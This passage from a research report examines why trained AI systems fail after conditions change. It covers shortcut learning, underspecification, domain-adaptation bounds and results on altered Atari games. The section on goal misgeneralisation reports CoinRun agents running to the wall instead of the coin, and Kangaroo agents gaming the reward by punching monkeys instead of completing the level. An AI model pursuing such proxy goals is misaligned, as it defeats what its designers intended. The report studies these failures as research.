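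The pattern failed for tissue slides. Models that were 95% accurate at recognising tumours in slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from a hospital they had never seen. There is no useful baseline in such a case. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that the slope can also be negative. If the training data contain errors and many features that are irrelevant to the task, the models that do best in familiar conditions can do worst after the shift.

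### Recovery after an unannounced change

A single score after the change cannot show whether a system recovers by itself, which is what the second premise is about. For that, one has to leave the system running and record its score $s(t)$ at each time $t$ after the change. Three quantities describe the curve. The first score, $s(0)$, is the zero-shot performance. The time to recover is

$$T = \min\{t : s(t) \ge q \cdot s_{\text{before}}\},$$

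where $s_{\text{before}}$ is the score before the change and $q$ is a chosen fraction, say 0.95. The final level is where $s(t)$ settles, which may be too low for the system ever to count as recovered.

*NovGrid* (2022), a simple grid world for testing how agents respond to changes, gives an example in which an agent's reward was 0.22 after one episode in the altered world. The agent took about 300,000 more training steps to settle at 0.8, below its old level. Whether that is a good recovery depends on how long the user can wait. Suppose one agent wins 20% of its first ten games after a change and 70% from then on, while another wins 50% throughout. The first agent has the better average only if the test lasts more than 25 games.

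The most elaborate attempt to measure recovery was probably SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. Its organisers wanted agents that cope with unannounced changes, which they called novelties. Kejriwal and Thomas (2025), in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, describe how the programme tested agents on the board game Monopoly. (They wrote the article soon after demonstrating the software in late 2020.)

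An outside team built an agent, and the evaluators entered it in a tournament of, for instance, 40 games. The first few games followed the normal rules and established the agent's usual win rate. From some later game on, the evaluators applied a novelty to every game. The team did not know what the novelty would be or exactly when it would begin, and the agent could not go offline to retrain. The evaluators recorded the agent's average win rate after the change and its win rate towards the end of the tournament. The agent also had to signal when it was confident that something had changed.

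Some of the novelties look trivial but alter the best strategy. In Monopoly, a player must own both of the two most expensive properties, Park Place and Boardwalk, before building on either. If only Boardwalk turns lime green, it becomes a separate colour group, and whoever buys it can start building at once, but if both properties turn lime green, nothing of substance changes. Other novelties added dice or stretched the tax squares. According to *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023), SAIL-ON's full scheme also covered changes of rules and goals, and so included changes of task specification.

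In *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021) report results for their Monopoly agent, which an independent team evaluated in trials of 100 games. Before any change, the agent won 76% of games against three opponents supplied by the evaluators. The table shows its share of wins after the change and, in brackets, the share of trials in which it correctly detected the change without an earlier false alarm.

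| Kind of change | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of object or action | 71% (40%) | 65% (47%) | 29% (48%) |
| Changed attributes, such as rents | 70% (90%) | 94% (90%) | 62% (75%) |
| Changed positions or colour groups | 75% (52%) | 78% (32%) | 82% (32%) |

In eight of the nine conditions the agent lost at most 15 points, and in three of those it won more often than before. No human repaired it during a trial, so this narrow system is a counterexample to the second premise for many of the changes. However, its designers had helped it in advance by building it to estimate the value of the position each move would produce, using quantities such as rents and dice probabilities that it updated as it played. The drop to 29% came with hard changes that introduced new kinds of object or action. McCarthy's remark that a program can learn only what it can represent would explain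 the drop, but this is a guess because the evaluators kept the details of the changes secret.

The opponents could not adapt, so high scores such as 94% may owe as much to their failure to adapt as to the agent's skill. Detection was also a poor guide to performance. With hard changes to positions and colours, the agent won 82% of its games but correctly detected the change in only 32% of trials.

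Even SAIL-ON's main summary measure, novelty reaction performance, has more than one definition. Kejriwal and Thomas describe it as the percentage change in an agent's own share of wins. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues divide the agent's share of wins after the change by a baseline agent's share before it. If the baseline agent had won 50% of its games, an agent that fell from 80% to 50% would score 1.0 by the second definition, and one that stayed at 45% would score 0.9. By the first definition, the agent that fell would show a 37.5% drop and the other would show no change.

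A measure can also give credit for stopping safely. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) describes simulated missions in which an agent receives 1 point for destroying its target without friendly casualties, half a point for aborting without casualties, and nothing if it runs out of time. Most of the measures above would score a system that recognises its limits and stops no higher than one that confidently gives a wrong answer, as MYCIN did when it gave the wrong treatment for cholera.

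### Chollet on skill and how a system acquired it

A self-driving system that performs equally well in sunshine and in fog may have coped with fog by itself, or its engineers may have trained it on a million foggy journeys. None of the measures described so far can distinguish these cases. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, thought the difference essential. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he makes much the same complaint as Goertzel about the AI systems of the time, calling them brittle and unable to take on new tasks without a great deal of human work. He argues that tests of skill cannot show whether systems are improving in this respect, because developers can "buy" skill.

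Developers can give a system skill at a task through built-in knowledge, as the programmers of Deep Blue did, or through training data. Chollet's example of using data is a table that stores game situations with a good action for each. When a new situation comes up, the program finds the most similar stored one and takes its action. With unlimited data, this program could master any video game, but it would be no better at handling anything unlike its stored examples. Chollet accepts that skill is the right thing to measure if people only want the system to do the task as originally specified.

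François Chollet's "On the Measure of Intelligence" distinguishes two kinds of generalisation. System-centric generalisation is the ability to handle situations the system has not met before. Developer-aware generalisation also requires that the system's developer has not met them. If a developer who has encountered fog writes a rule for it into a program that has not, the program's success in fog counts only as system-centric generalisation.

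Chollet also grades generalisation by how far it reaches. Local generalisation means handling new cases from a known distribution, such as unseen photographs of cats and dogs. He calls this "robustness", using the word more narrowly than this report does. Broad generalisation covers unforeseen situations within a wide category of tasks, as when a domestic robot makes coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalisation covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with old ones.

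He then defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. In outline, each task contributes

$$\text{value of the task} \times \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}\right],$$

and a system's intelligence is the average over a chosen set of tasks. Priors are the relevant information in the system at the start, and experience is the relevant new information it receives in training. If two systems reach the same skill on equally difficult tasks and one needed twice as much information, it gets half the score.

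Generalisation difficulty measures how far the solution goes beyond what training and the developer supplied:

$$GD = \frac{H(S \mid S_{\text{train}}, I_0)}{H(S)}.$$

Here $S$ is the shortest program that performs well enough in the test, $S_{\text{train}}$ is the shortest program that performs perfectly in training, and $I_0$ is the system before training. $H(S)$ is the length of the shortest description of $S$, and the numerator is that length when $S_{\text{train}}$ and $I_0$ are already given. If $S$ takes 1,000 bits to describe on its own but only 300 given $S_{\text{train}}$ and $I_0$, the difficulty is 0.3. If the developer built the whole solution into the system, the difficulty is close to 0.

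There is no general procedure for computing these shortest descriptions, so the formula works better as a guide to designing tests than as a measure. Chollet says that fully quantifying prior knowledge would be impractical. He recommends comparing how much experience systems with similar prior knowledge need to reach the same level of skill.

One reply comes from a speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), who grants that efficiency in acquiring skill is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to it. A more practical objection is that passengers in fog have no reason to care whether the car's competence came from a million foggy journeys or from ingenuity. The first premise concerns only how much a change reduces performance, so robustness gained through broader training is as good as any other. Chollet's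 distinction matters for changes that nobody foresaw, and for the third premise, since a system that merely had broader training has not shown that it adapts better.

### What a fair comparison needs

The developers should not know the changes in advance. SAIL-ON kept the changes used in its evaluations secret, and Chollet withheld 200 of the puzzles in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a test he designed. Blüml and colleagues published more than 200 variations of Atari games and warn that future agents may overfit to them. Information about the changes can also leak through model selection. Engineers usually train many versions of a model and keep the best one, and if they choose it by its score on the changed condition, that condition is no longer new.

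Uneven procedures like this can create the appearance of progress. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine training methods on seven collections of images under equal conditions, with explicit rules for choosing the final model. Ordinary training just minimises average error, but when carefully implemented it did as well as the best specialised methods. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) takes a similar approach to models that combine several kinds of input. It compares nine methods using the same underlying networks, data splits, tuning and model selection, and also tests them with corrupted or missing inputs.

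A human baseline is necessary because some changes are hard for everyone. People can easily find nearly the shortest route through a small set of points. But Chollet reports that when researchers asked for the longest route instead, people did worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. Even a general intelligence can therefore lose much of its competence when a task changes slightly. In *NovPhy* (2023), people who played the altered physical puzzles scored above 80% in most scenarios, so impossible puzzles could not explain an agent's failure there.

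The changes should include some that make the task easier. A system may do worse on a harder version because of the added difficulty, but difficulty can't explain a drop in performance when the cars in a road-crossing game have stopped moving. Harder versions are still useful for comparing how quickly human and machine performance declines. Blüml and colleagues acknowledge that their variations have no common scale of difficulty, which makes it hard to judge how much a given drop matters.

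Equal training exposure may be the hardest condition to meet. The agents in the Atari study trained on 200 million frames, which is more than a month of continuous play at 60 frames a second. The human volunteers practised for only 10 to 15 minutes, but they already had decades of experience with moving objects. It isn't clear how to compare the two kinds of experience, so a study should at least report both.

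Researchers also have to check that the "new" condition was absent from training, which is especially difficult for models trained on very large datasets. Taori and colleagues found that some models trained on a billion Instagram images did unusually well on drawings and other artistic renditions of objects. They could not say how many such pictures the Instagram data contained, so the models may have generalised from photographs or may have seen many drawings in training. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) raises a similar problem with the common practice of starting from a model that someone else has trained on other data.

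A change must also affect what a competent system should do, unlike turning both Monopoly properties green. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) checks for this in its tests of agents that operate a computer through typed commands. An automated validator compares successful attempts at the original and altered tasks, looking for concrete differences such as different commands, a way around a removed tool or a response to changed permissions.

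Finally, the grading has to be accurate enough to detect the loss. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), an audit of tests for AI agents, cites an estimate by Zhu and colleagues that WebArena, which sets tasks on websites, misstates performance by 1.4 to 5.2%. They attributed this to loose matching of answers and to the use of a language model as a judge without checking its accuracy. If a grader makes the same errors before and after a change, the errors may largely cancel out in the absolute drop. But if the change leads a system to phrase correct answers differently and the grader rejects them, the grading error will look like a loss of competence.

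## Why a trained system loses competence when conditions change

A drop in score shows how much competence a system has lost, but not why. The cause matters because a repair that works for one kind of failure may do nothing for another. Research on trained systems points to at least four causes. The system may have learned a cue that only happens to accompany the right answer. Many models may fit the training data but behave differently under new conditions. The new situation may be unlike anything in the data. Or the system may have learned the wrong goal. These causes overlap, and one failure can have several.

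### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in training but is not what the task is about. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which a small neural network (a model made of layers of simple calculations) sorted pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing when position no longer indicated the shape.

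The labels were correct. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (moons are smaller than stars) all separate these pictures, and a rule based on any of the three passes a test on held-back pictures. People consider shape the right rule, but training only reduces the average error, and sorting by position reduces it just as well. The model's design also matters. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which applies the same calculation to every part of a picture, could not have learned to sort by position.

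*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a shortcut in Pong, a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The computer-controlled opponent follows the ball's height with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 99.6%. An agent can therefore position its own paddle correctly by matching the opponent's, without following the ball. The opponent's paddle may even be the more reliable guide, because the ball flickers on the screen.

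Researchers built agents whose decisions people can read. These agents turn the screen into a list of objects, calculate relations such as distances, and choose a move with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions. This let the researchers see that the Pong agent relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. When they made the opponent invisible but left its play unchanged, both the readable agents and ordinary neural-network agents dropped to the level of random play.

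Importance maps had not revealed this weakness. These maps highlight the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's choice of move, and for the neural-network agents they highlighted the ball and both paddles. They showed that the opponent's paddle affected the choice, but not how. The maps would look much the same whether the agent was watching that paddle to hit the ball past it, as a good player must, or using it to work out where the ball was.

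Hiding the opponent is an imperfect test, because an agent might fail simply because it has never seen a court with one paddle. Blüml and colleagues used a variation in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. This should make the game no harder for a player who watches the ball. The table shows scores (the agent's points minus the opponent's) for agents trained with six methods. A game ends when one side reaches 21 points.

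| Training method | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stops moving |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Five of the six went from winning to losing heavily, as one would expect if they had been following the opponent's paddle. IMPALA lost only three points, so the correlation does not lead every agent to rely on the shortcut. It isn't clear why IMPALA lost so little, because it used a different network as well as a different training method and was a mediocre player to begin with.

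Delfosse and colleagues fixed their readable agents by removing the opponent from the list of objects and training again. The new agents could play with the opponent hidden. The shortcut had not raised scores in the ordinary game, where the new agents averaged 17.5 points and agents that could still use the shortcut averaged 17.2.

### Underspecification

The two sets of Pong agents scored about the same in ordinary conditions but differed completely once the opponent disappeared. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on data held back from training. Which model the engineers get depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed, a number that sets the model's starting parameters and the other random choices in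 training.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test photographs, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. The researchers found no clear correlation between the two scores, so the ordinary test was not useful for predicting which copies would do best on the pixelated photographs.

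Underspecification explains only a small part of this failure, however. All 50 copies did badly on pixelated photographs, and their average fell by 56 points. Changing the seed typically moved the result by only two or three points, so something else must explain why every copy did badly.

The choice of random seed had a larger effect in a test of BERT, a language model trained on Wikipedia and books. The researchers made 100 versions with different seeds and trained them further to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The researchers then checked whether, in sentences where the grammar settles the answer, the versions were still more willing to link "she" to professions that employ more women. Across versions, the correlation between this willingness and real employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Engineers who looked only at accuracy would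 have had no reason to prefer one version to another.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which a model must use a misleading cue to get the best possible training score. Their example of structural failure is a program that diagnoses skin cancer from photographs. Doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they judged to be cancerous, perhaps using information that the photographs don't show, so a model that ignores the ink will score worse on these photographs than one that uses it. Retraining with another random seed won't help, and the engineers need photographs without ink. If the training procedure is merely underspecified, another model with the same ordinary score may cope better with changed conditions, and engineers can look for it by training several versions and testing each under those conditions.

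Pong is an intermediate case. The readable agents played just as well when they ignored the opponent, so the failure was not structural, but most of the training methods still produced agents that relied on the opponent as a shortcut.

### Situations missing from the data

A model also has to give some output for situations that its training data do not cover. The data then say little about which output is right, even if the model's general form is perfect. D'Amour and colleagues show this with a simulated epidemic. The number of infected people $I$ changes according to

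$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{S}{N}\,I - \frac{I}{D},$$

where $N$ is the size of the population, $S$ is the number of people who can still catch the disease, $\beta$ is the rate of transmission, and $D$ is how long a person stays infectious. The researchers generated the epidemic from this very model, so a forecaster only had to find the right $\beta$ and $D$.

Early in the epidemic, almost everyone can still catch the disease, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and the equation reduces to

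$$\frac{dI}{dt} \approx \left(\beta - \frac{1}{D}\right) I.$$

The early data determine the difference $\beta - 1/D$ but not the two numbers separately. If infections grow by about 10% a day, $\beta = 0.2$ and $D = 10$ days fit the data just as well as $\beta = 0.6$ and $D = 2$ days. With the first pair, about 15% of the population is infected at the peak, and with the second, about 1.5%. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs whose predicted peaks were orders of magnitude apart. The forecast depended on the value of $D$ from which the fitting procedure happened to start.

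Epidemiologists solve this problem with information from other sources, such as how long patients carry the virus and how often people meet. More data from the first weeks would not have solved it. A weather model has a similar problem when it has to forecast a hotter day than any in its records.

New equipment can also give a model inputs unlike its training data. The same researchers trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, then tested them on images from a type of camera not used in training. Accuracy varied more between the copies on the new camera than on the standard test. The researchers also checked the calibration of two copies, meaning how closely their predicted probabilities matched how often patients had the disease. The two copies were almost equally well calibrated on each of the four familiar cameras, but clearly differed on the new one.

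### What the domain-adaptation bound does and does not predict

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, ask when a classifier trained in one domain, the source, can be expected to do well in another, the target. Their best-known answer is an upper limit on the error in the target domain:

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda.$$

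- $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is the share of target cases that model $h$ gets wrong.
- $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the share of source cases it gets wrong, which engineers can estimate with an ordinary test.
- $d(S,T)$ is the divergence between the domains. Take any two models of the kind under consideration and note how often they disagree with each other in each domain. Half the divergence is the largest change in that rate for any pair. It can be estimated from inputs alone, without any correct answers from the target domain.
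- $\lambda$ is the best joint error. It is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single model of this kind can achieve. If it is large, no such model is good in both domains.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the model with the lowest combined error on the source and target domains. If $h$ is wrong on a target case, then either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two models disagree, so $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is at most $\varepsilon_T(h^*)$ plus their rate of disagreement in the target domain. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement in the source domain by at most half the divergence. Two models can disagree on a source case only if at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement there is at most $\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, since $\varepsilon_S(h^*) + \varepsilon_T(h^*) = \lambda$.

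D'Amour and colleagues also tested their ResNet-50 copies on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs that show familiar objects in unusual settings. On average, pairs of copies disagreed on 24.5% of the ordinary photographs in the matching categories and 50.9% of the ObjectNet photographs. This increase of 26 percentage points means that half the divergence must be at least 0.26.

The bound only limits how large the target error can be, so a large divergence doesn't mean that a model will fail. If the source error is 5%, half the divergence is 0.30 and $\lambda$ is 0.02, the target error is at most 37%, but it could still be 3%.

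The bound is often far too high because the divergence depends on the worst pair of models, not on the model in use. Suppose that a new clinic's photographs are all brighter than the old clinic's. Two models that treat bright pictures in opposite ways might agree on every old photograph and disagree on every new one, which would make half the divergence equal to 1. The bound would then allow any error rate, even though a model that ignores brightness would lose no accuracy. Large neural networks can represent so many rules that such a pair will often exist.

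The bound is more useful as a reassurance, because if the divergence and $\lambda$ are both small, the target error can't be much higher than the source error. But $\lambda$ depends on the correct answers in the target domain, which engineers may not have. In the yes-or-no task with swapped labels, the divergence is zero because the inputs are the same, but every model's source and target errors add up to 1, so $\lambda$ is 1 and the bound doesn't rule out any target error.

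The divergence also depends on what information the model receives. In the earlier paper *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and colleagues write that a good representation of the inputs is intuitively a crucial factor. The repair in Pong fits this idea. After the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects, hiding it on the screen no longer changed the agent's input.

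### A wrongly learned goal

An agent can also keep its skill after a change but use it for the wrong purpose. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this in CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only thing that earns points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

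The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the hazards, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It seemed to have learned "move right" instead of "get the coin". Both rules had earned the same reward in training, and "move right" was probably easier to learn.

The researchers made the wall permeable to test whether the agent was heading for it or just moving right. The agent went straight through in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall. Its critic, the component that estimates future reward and guides training, gave its highest values to positions next to the wall, and the presence of a coin did not significantly change those estimates. So the critic and the part of the agent that chose its moves had learned different substitutes for the coin.

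Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies, gets stuck or acts aimlessly. Their formal test asks which of two explanations makes the agent's path $\tau$ more probable:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The first expression, $p_{\text{agt}}$, assumes that the path came from an agent pursuing some reward function $R$, and averages over the possible reward functions with weights $\eta(R)$. The second, $p_{\text{dev}}$, assumes that it came from a device $d$, a policy that optimises nothing in particular. An agent has misgeneralised its goal if its reward is low but $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$. In a small grid world, the researchers calculated a probability of more than 99.9% that a path to the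 goal's old location came from a goal-directed agent. For a path that got stuck after the starting point had moved, the probability was about 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so in CoinRun they judged the goal from the agent's behaviour.

Sometimes it isn't clear that the learned goal is wrong. One agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When researchers gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training hadn't determined whether the goal was the color or the shape, so whether this counts as a failure depends on what the designers wanted.

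The distinction affects which further training will help. An agent that falls into pits needs more practice with pits, but one that runs past the coin won't improve with more practice on levels where the coin is at the end, and may just get better at running past it. It needs levels where going right is not enough to get the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in only 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which the coin appeared anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training, and the agent then coped with coins anywhere. Such small changes do not always work. In a maze where the goal was at first always in the top right corner, agents kept using location as a guide until the goal was placed across quite a large area during training.

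A human chose the new levels in these repairs. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning in the changed levels, where it received no information about reward, and reports that it pursued the coin correctly. If that result holds in other environments, an agent could correct some mistaken goals after release.

A wrongly learned goal also differs from a badly chosen reward. In the Atari game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive child, but punching monkeys earns more points. Delfosse and colleagues found that agents scored well by punching monkeys and never completed the level. The agents had learned the behavior that earned points, so the researchers corrected this by adding a reward for approaching the child, whereas in CoinRun the reward was already correct.

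### Is narrowness to blame?

All four mechanisms are compatible with Goertzel's view that small changes can make narrow systems much less competent, but they do not show that narrowness is the reason. These weaknesses may instead affect any system that learns from correlations, however many tasks it can do.

There is good evidence for this alternative. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint, though they seemed to be telling colours apart despite their poor colour vision. They lost this ability when the researchers controlled for odour. Similarly, students who memorise a chapter can pass a multiple-choice exam without understanding it. Neither rats nor students are narrow systems in any ordinary sense. Geirhos and colleagues also argue that very large datasets still contain many shortcuts, because some misleading links are part of the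 world, such as the link between cows and the grass where they spend most of their time.

Goal misgeneralisation requires some variety in training. Langosco and colleagues note that agents trained on too little variety tend to memorise sequences of actions, which fail outright in a new level. The CoinRun agent could competently pursue the wrong goal only because it had learned to handle levels it had never seen.

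Broader training seems to reduce the losses. D'Amour and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with BiT, a larger model first trained on about 300 million images. BiT's odds of a correct answer were twice those of ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs (86.2% accuracy compared with 75.9%) and five times as high on pixelated ones (55.5% compared with 19.7%). It is unclear how much of the gain came from the additional images and how much from the larger network. BiT was still underspecified. The standard deviation in accuracy between copies was 1.9 points on photographs with altered contrast, compared with 0.1 on the ordinary test.

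People also seem to depend less on shortcuts than these models do. According to Geirhos and colleagues, people recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, but removing those surroundings harms their performance much less than it harms the models'. One plausible reason is that people use the same knowledge for many purposes. A Pong agent only ever needs to locate the ball when the opponent's paddle also indicates its position, whereas a person who has played catch, tennis and football has learned to follow a ball in games without such a paddle.

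Learning by correlation therefore seems to cause these failures, and narrow training leaves more of the misleading correlations intact. Broader training helps only if it breaks the particular correlation the system relies on. In a repeat of the standard *CoinRun* experiment, the agent trained on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. Training on another 100,000 levels of the same kind would have exposed the agent to more varied pits and monsters, but would have given it no reason to prefer the coin to the wall.

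## Game-playing agents in altered versions of their games

Games are convenient for testing the first premise because researchers can change one detail, keep everything else fixed and compare scores. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) did this in *Schema Networks* with Breakout, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. They trained an agent on the ordinary game and then moved the paddle slightly closer to the bricks, and the agent could hardly play. Their own system, which had learned rules about how objects move and collide, still played well.

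Training on a single layout does little to make an agent learn behaviour that works on others. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games (including CoinRun) whose levels a program generates at random. Agents trained on a few hundred levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. The gap narrowed as the number of training levels grew, though closing it could take about 10,000 levels. However, the new levels came from the same generator as the training levels. As with the coin in CoinRun, extra levels of the same kind may not prepare an agent for a change in a detail that was the same in all of them.

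### The HackAtari experiments

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues tested changes of that sort in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, a preprint presented at two workshops in 2025. Their tool, HackAtari, offers more than 224 variations of 33 Atari games. An Atari console keeps the current state of a game, such as the positions and colours of objects, in a small working memory. HackAtari overwrites parts of this memory while the game runs, for example to hold a car in place. It can change only what the memory contains. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, points out that HackAtari can stop monkeys from appearing in Kangaroo but cannot move the ladders, because the console does not store their positions there.

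Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues tested six standard agents on altered versions of games. Their score tables list 32 variations of 17 games, though the paper is inconsistent about the number tested. DQN learns to estimate how much reward will follow from each action, and C51, i-DQN and M-DQN refine it. PPO and IMPALA adjust their policies more directly. The researchers trained PPO themselves and took the other agents from public collections. Each agent had learned a single game from 200 million frames of the original version, and its parameters were frozen during the test.

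The agents played 30 episodes of each version. At every step the game had a one in four chance of repeating the previous action, which made it hard to succeed with a memorised sequence of moves. The scores below are averages over the middle half of the episodes, so a few very lucky or unlucky ones have no effect. The last column shows the human volunteers' scores, which the researchers averaged in a similar way. Each cell gives the score in the original game, then the score in the altered one.

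| Game and change | DQN | C51 | PPO | IMPALA | i-DQN | M-DQN | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: the cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 32 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 33 → 0 | 34 → 0 | 18 → 36 |
| Space Invaders: shields 3 pixels to the side | 4,173 → 475 | – | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 3,225 → 1,037 | 6,183 → 820 | 238 → 287 |
| Frostbite: ice floes in easier positions | 5,431 → 198 | 5,165 → 22 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 6,198 → 0 | 8,349 → 28 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
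| Boxing: the player's boxer is red | 92 → −2 | 77 → −7 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | 96 → −2 | 95 → −2 | −3 → −1 |
| Kangaroo: no dangers | 9,669 → 19 | 7,456 → 6 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 14,269 → 15 | 13,588 → 81 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Asterix: the hero is Obelix | 10,212 → 3,812 | 7,766 → 81,812 | 8,588 → 5,594 | 3,543 → 240,218 | 4,017 → 6,269 | 5,116 → 4,594 | 1,358 → 20,384 |

Random play scored 219 in the original Asterix and 2,063 in the Obelix version, so some of the large gains in that row come from the game. The researchers therefore also calculate a performance change, which is the change in a player's lead over random play as a share of the original lead:

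$$PC = \frac{(M_{\text{alt}} - R_{\text{alt}}) - (M_{\text{orig}} - R_{\text{orig}})}{|M_{\text{orig}} - R_{\text{orig}}|},$$

where $M$ is the player's score and $R$ is the random agent's score in the same version. In Space Invaders the random agent scored 138 in the original and 126 with the shields moved. DQN's lead over it therefore shrank from 4,035 points to 349, a performance change of −91%.

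The next table shows how often each agent did well in the 15 altered games that people also played, based on the rounded scores that were published. C51 has fewer games because nobody had published trained versions of it for all of them. The last column omits Bowling, where random play outscored five of the six trained agents even in the original game.

| Agent | Outscored people in the original | Outscored people in the altered game | Kept at least half of its lead over random play |
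|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 14 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 14 |
| C51 | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 9 |
| PPO | 12 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 2 of 14 |
| IMPALA | 12 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 5 of 14 |
| i-DQN | 14 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 2 of 14 |
| M-DQN | 14 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 2 of 14 |

This strongly supports the first premise, at least for agents that have learned a single fixed game, but the support isn't uniform. PPO lost more than half of its raw score in 18 of the 32 variations, but not in the other 14. Turning all the bricks in Breakout red didn't lower its score (391 points before, 413 after), while turning the paddle and ball red reduced it to 4 points. The researchers also chose the variations themselves, so the share of failures is weak evidence of how often a randomly chosen change would cause a failure.

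Most of these variations alter the context, but the version of River Raid that restricts firing is closer to a change of task specification. The scores of the five agents tested on it fell by 86% to 95%, while the volunteers' average score rose from 2,407 to 13,223.

### Easier games as a test

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. When the cars were stopped, four of the six agents almost never got the chicken across. Added difficulty can't explain this, because stopping the cars can't lower the best possible score, and the volunteers doubled their scores.

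A second version of Freeway stops the cars at the edge of the screen, so walking straight ahead should be enough. M-DQN, which had failed in the first version, made 40 crossings in this one, and PPO made 39, up from 8. But IMPALA fell from 35 crossings to 11. An agent that had learned to treat stationary cars as harmless would have done well in both versions.

Moving the shields in Space Invaders by up to three pixels hardly changes the game's difficulty. Yet DQN's score fell from 4,173 to 1,314 when the shields moved by one pixel, and to 475 when they moved by three. PPO scored slightly more than usual at one pixel and 18% less at three. DQN's original score is uncertain (the 95% confidence interval runs from 2,305 to 7,020), but it is clearly higher than its score at three pixels. The Atari screen is 160 pixels wide and PPO receives it shrunk to 84, so a three-pixel shift is less than two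 pixels in PPO's input.

Results from some of the "easier" games are harder to interpret. An agent that had learned to earn its points in Kangaroo by punching monkeys would score zero once the monkeys were gone, even if it played exactly as before. Seaquest without enemies has the same problem, because shooting them is a major source of points, and PPO, IMPALA and C51 all scored zero there. Plenty of points were still available by other means, since the volunteers' score rose from 2,626 to 12,192. These two collapses show that the agents had learned only one way of scoring, but they are weaker evidence than Freeway that an agent lost a skill it once had. In JAXtari, Delfosse and colleagues concede that some modifications change the objective, the difficulty or the best strategy, which makes score comparisons ambiguous. They recommend reporting changes of appearance, dynamics and reward separately.

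### IMPALA and the object-centred agents

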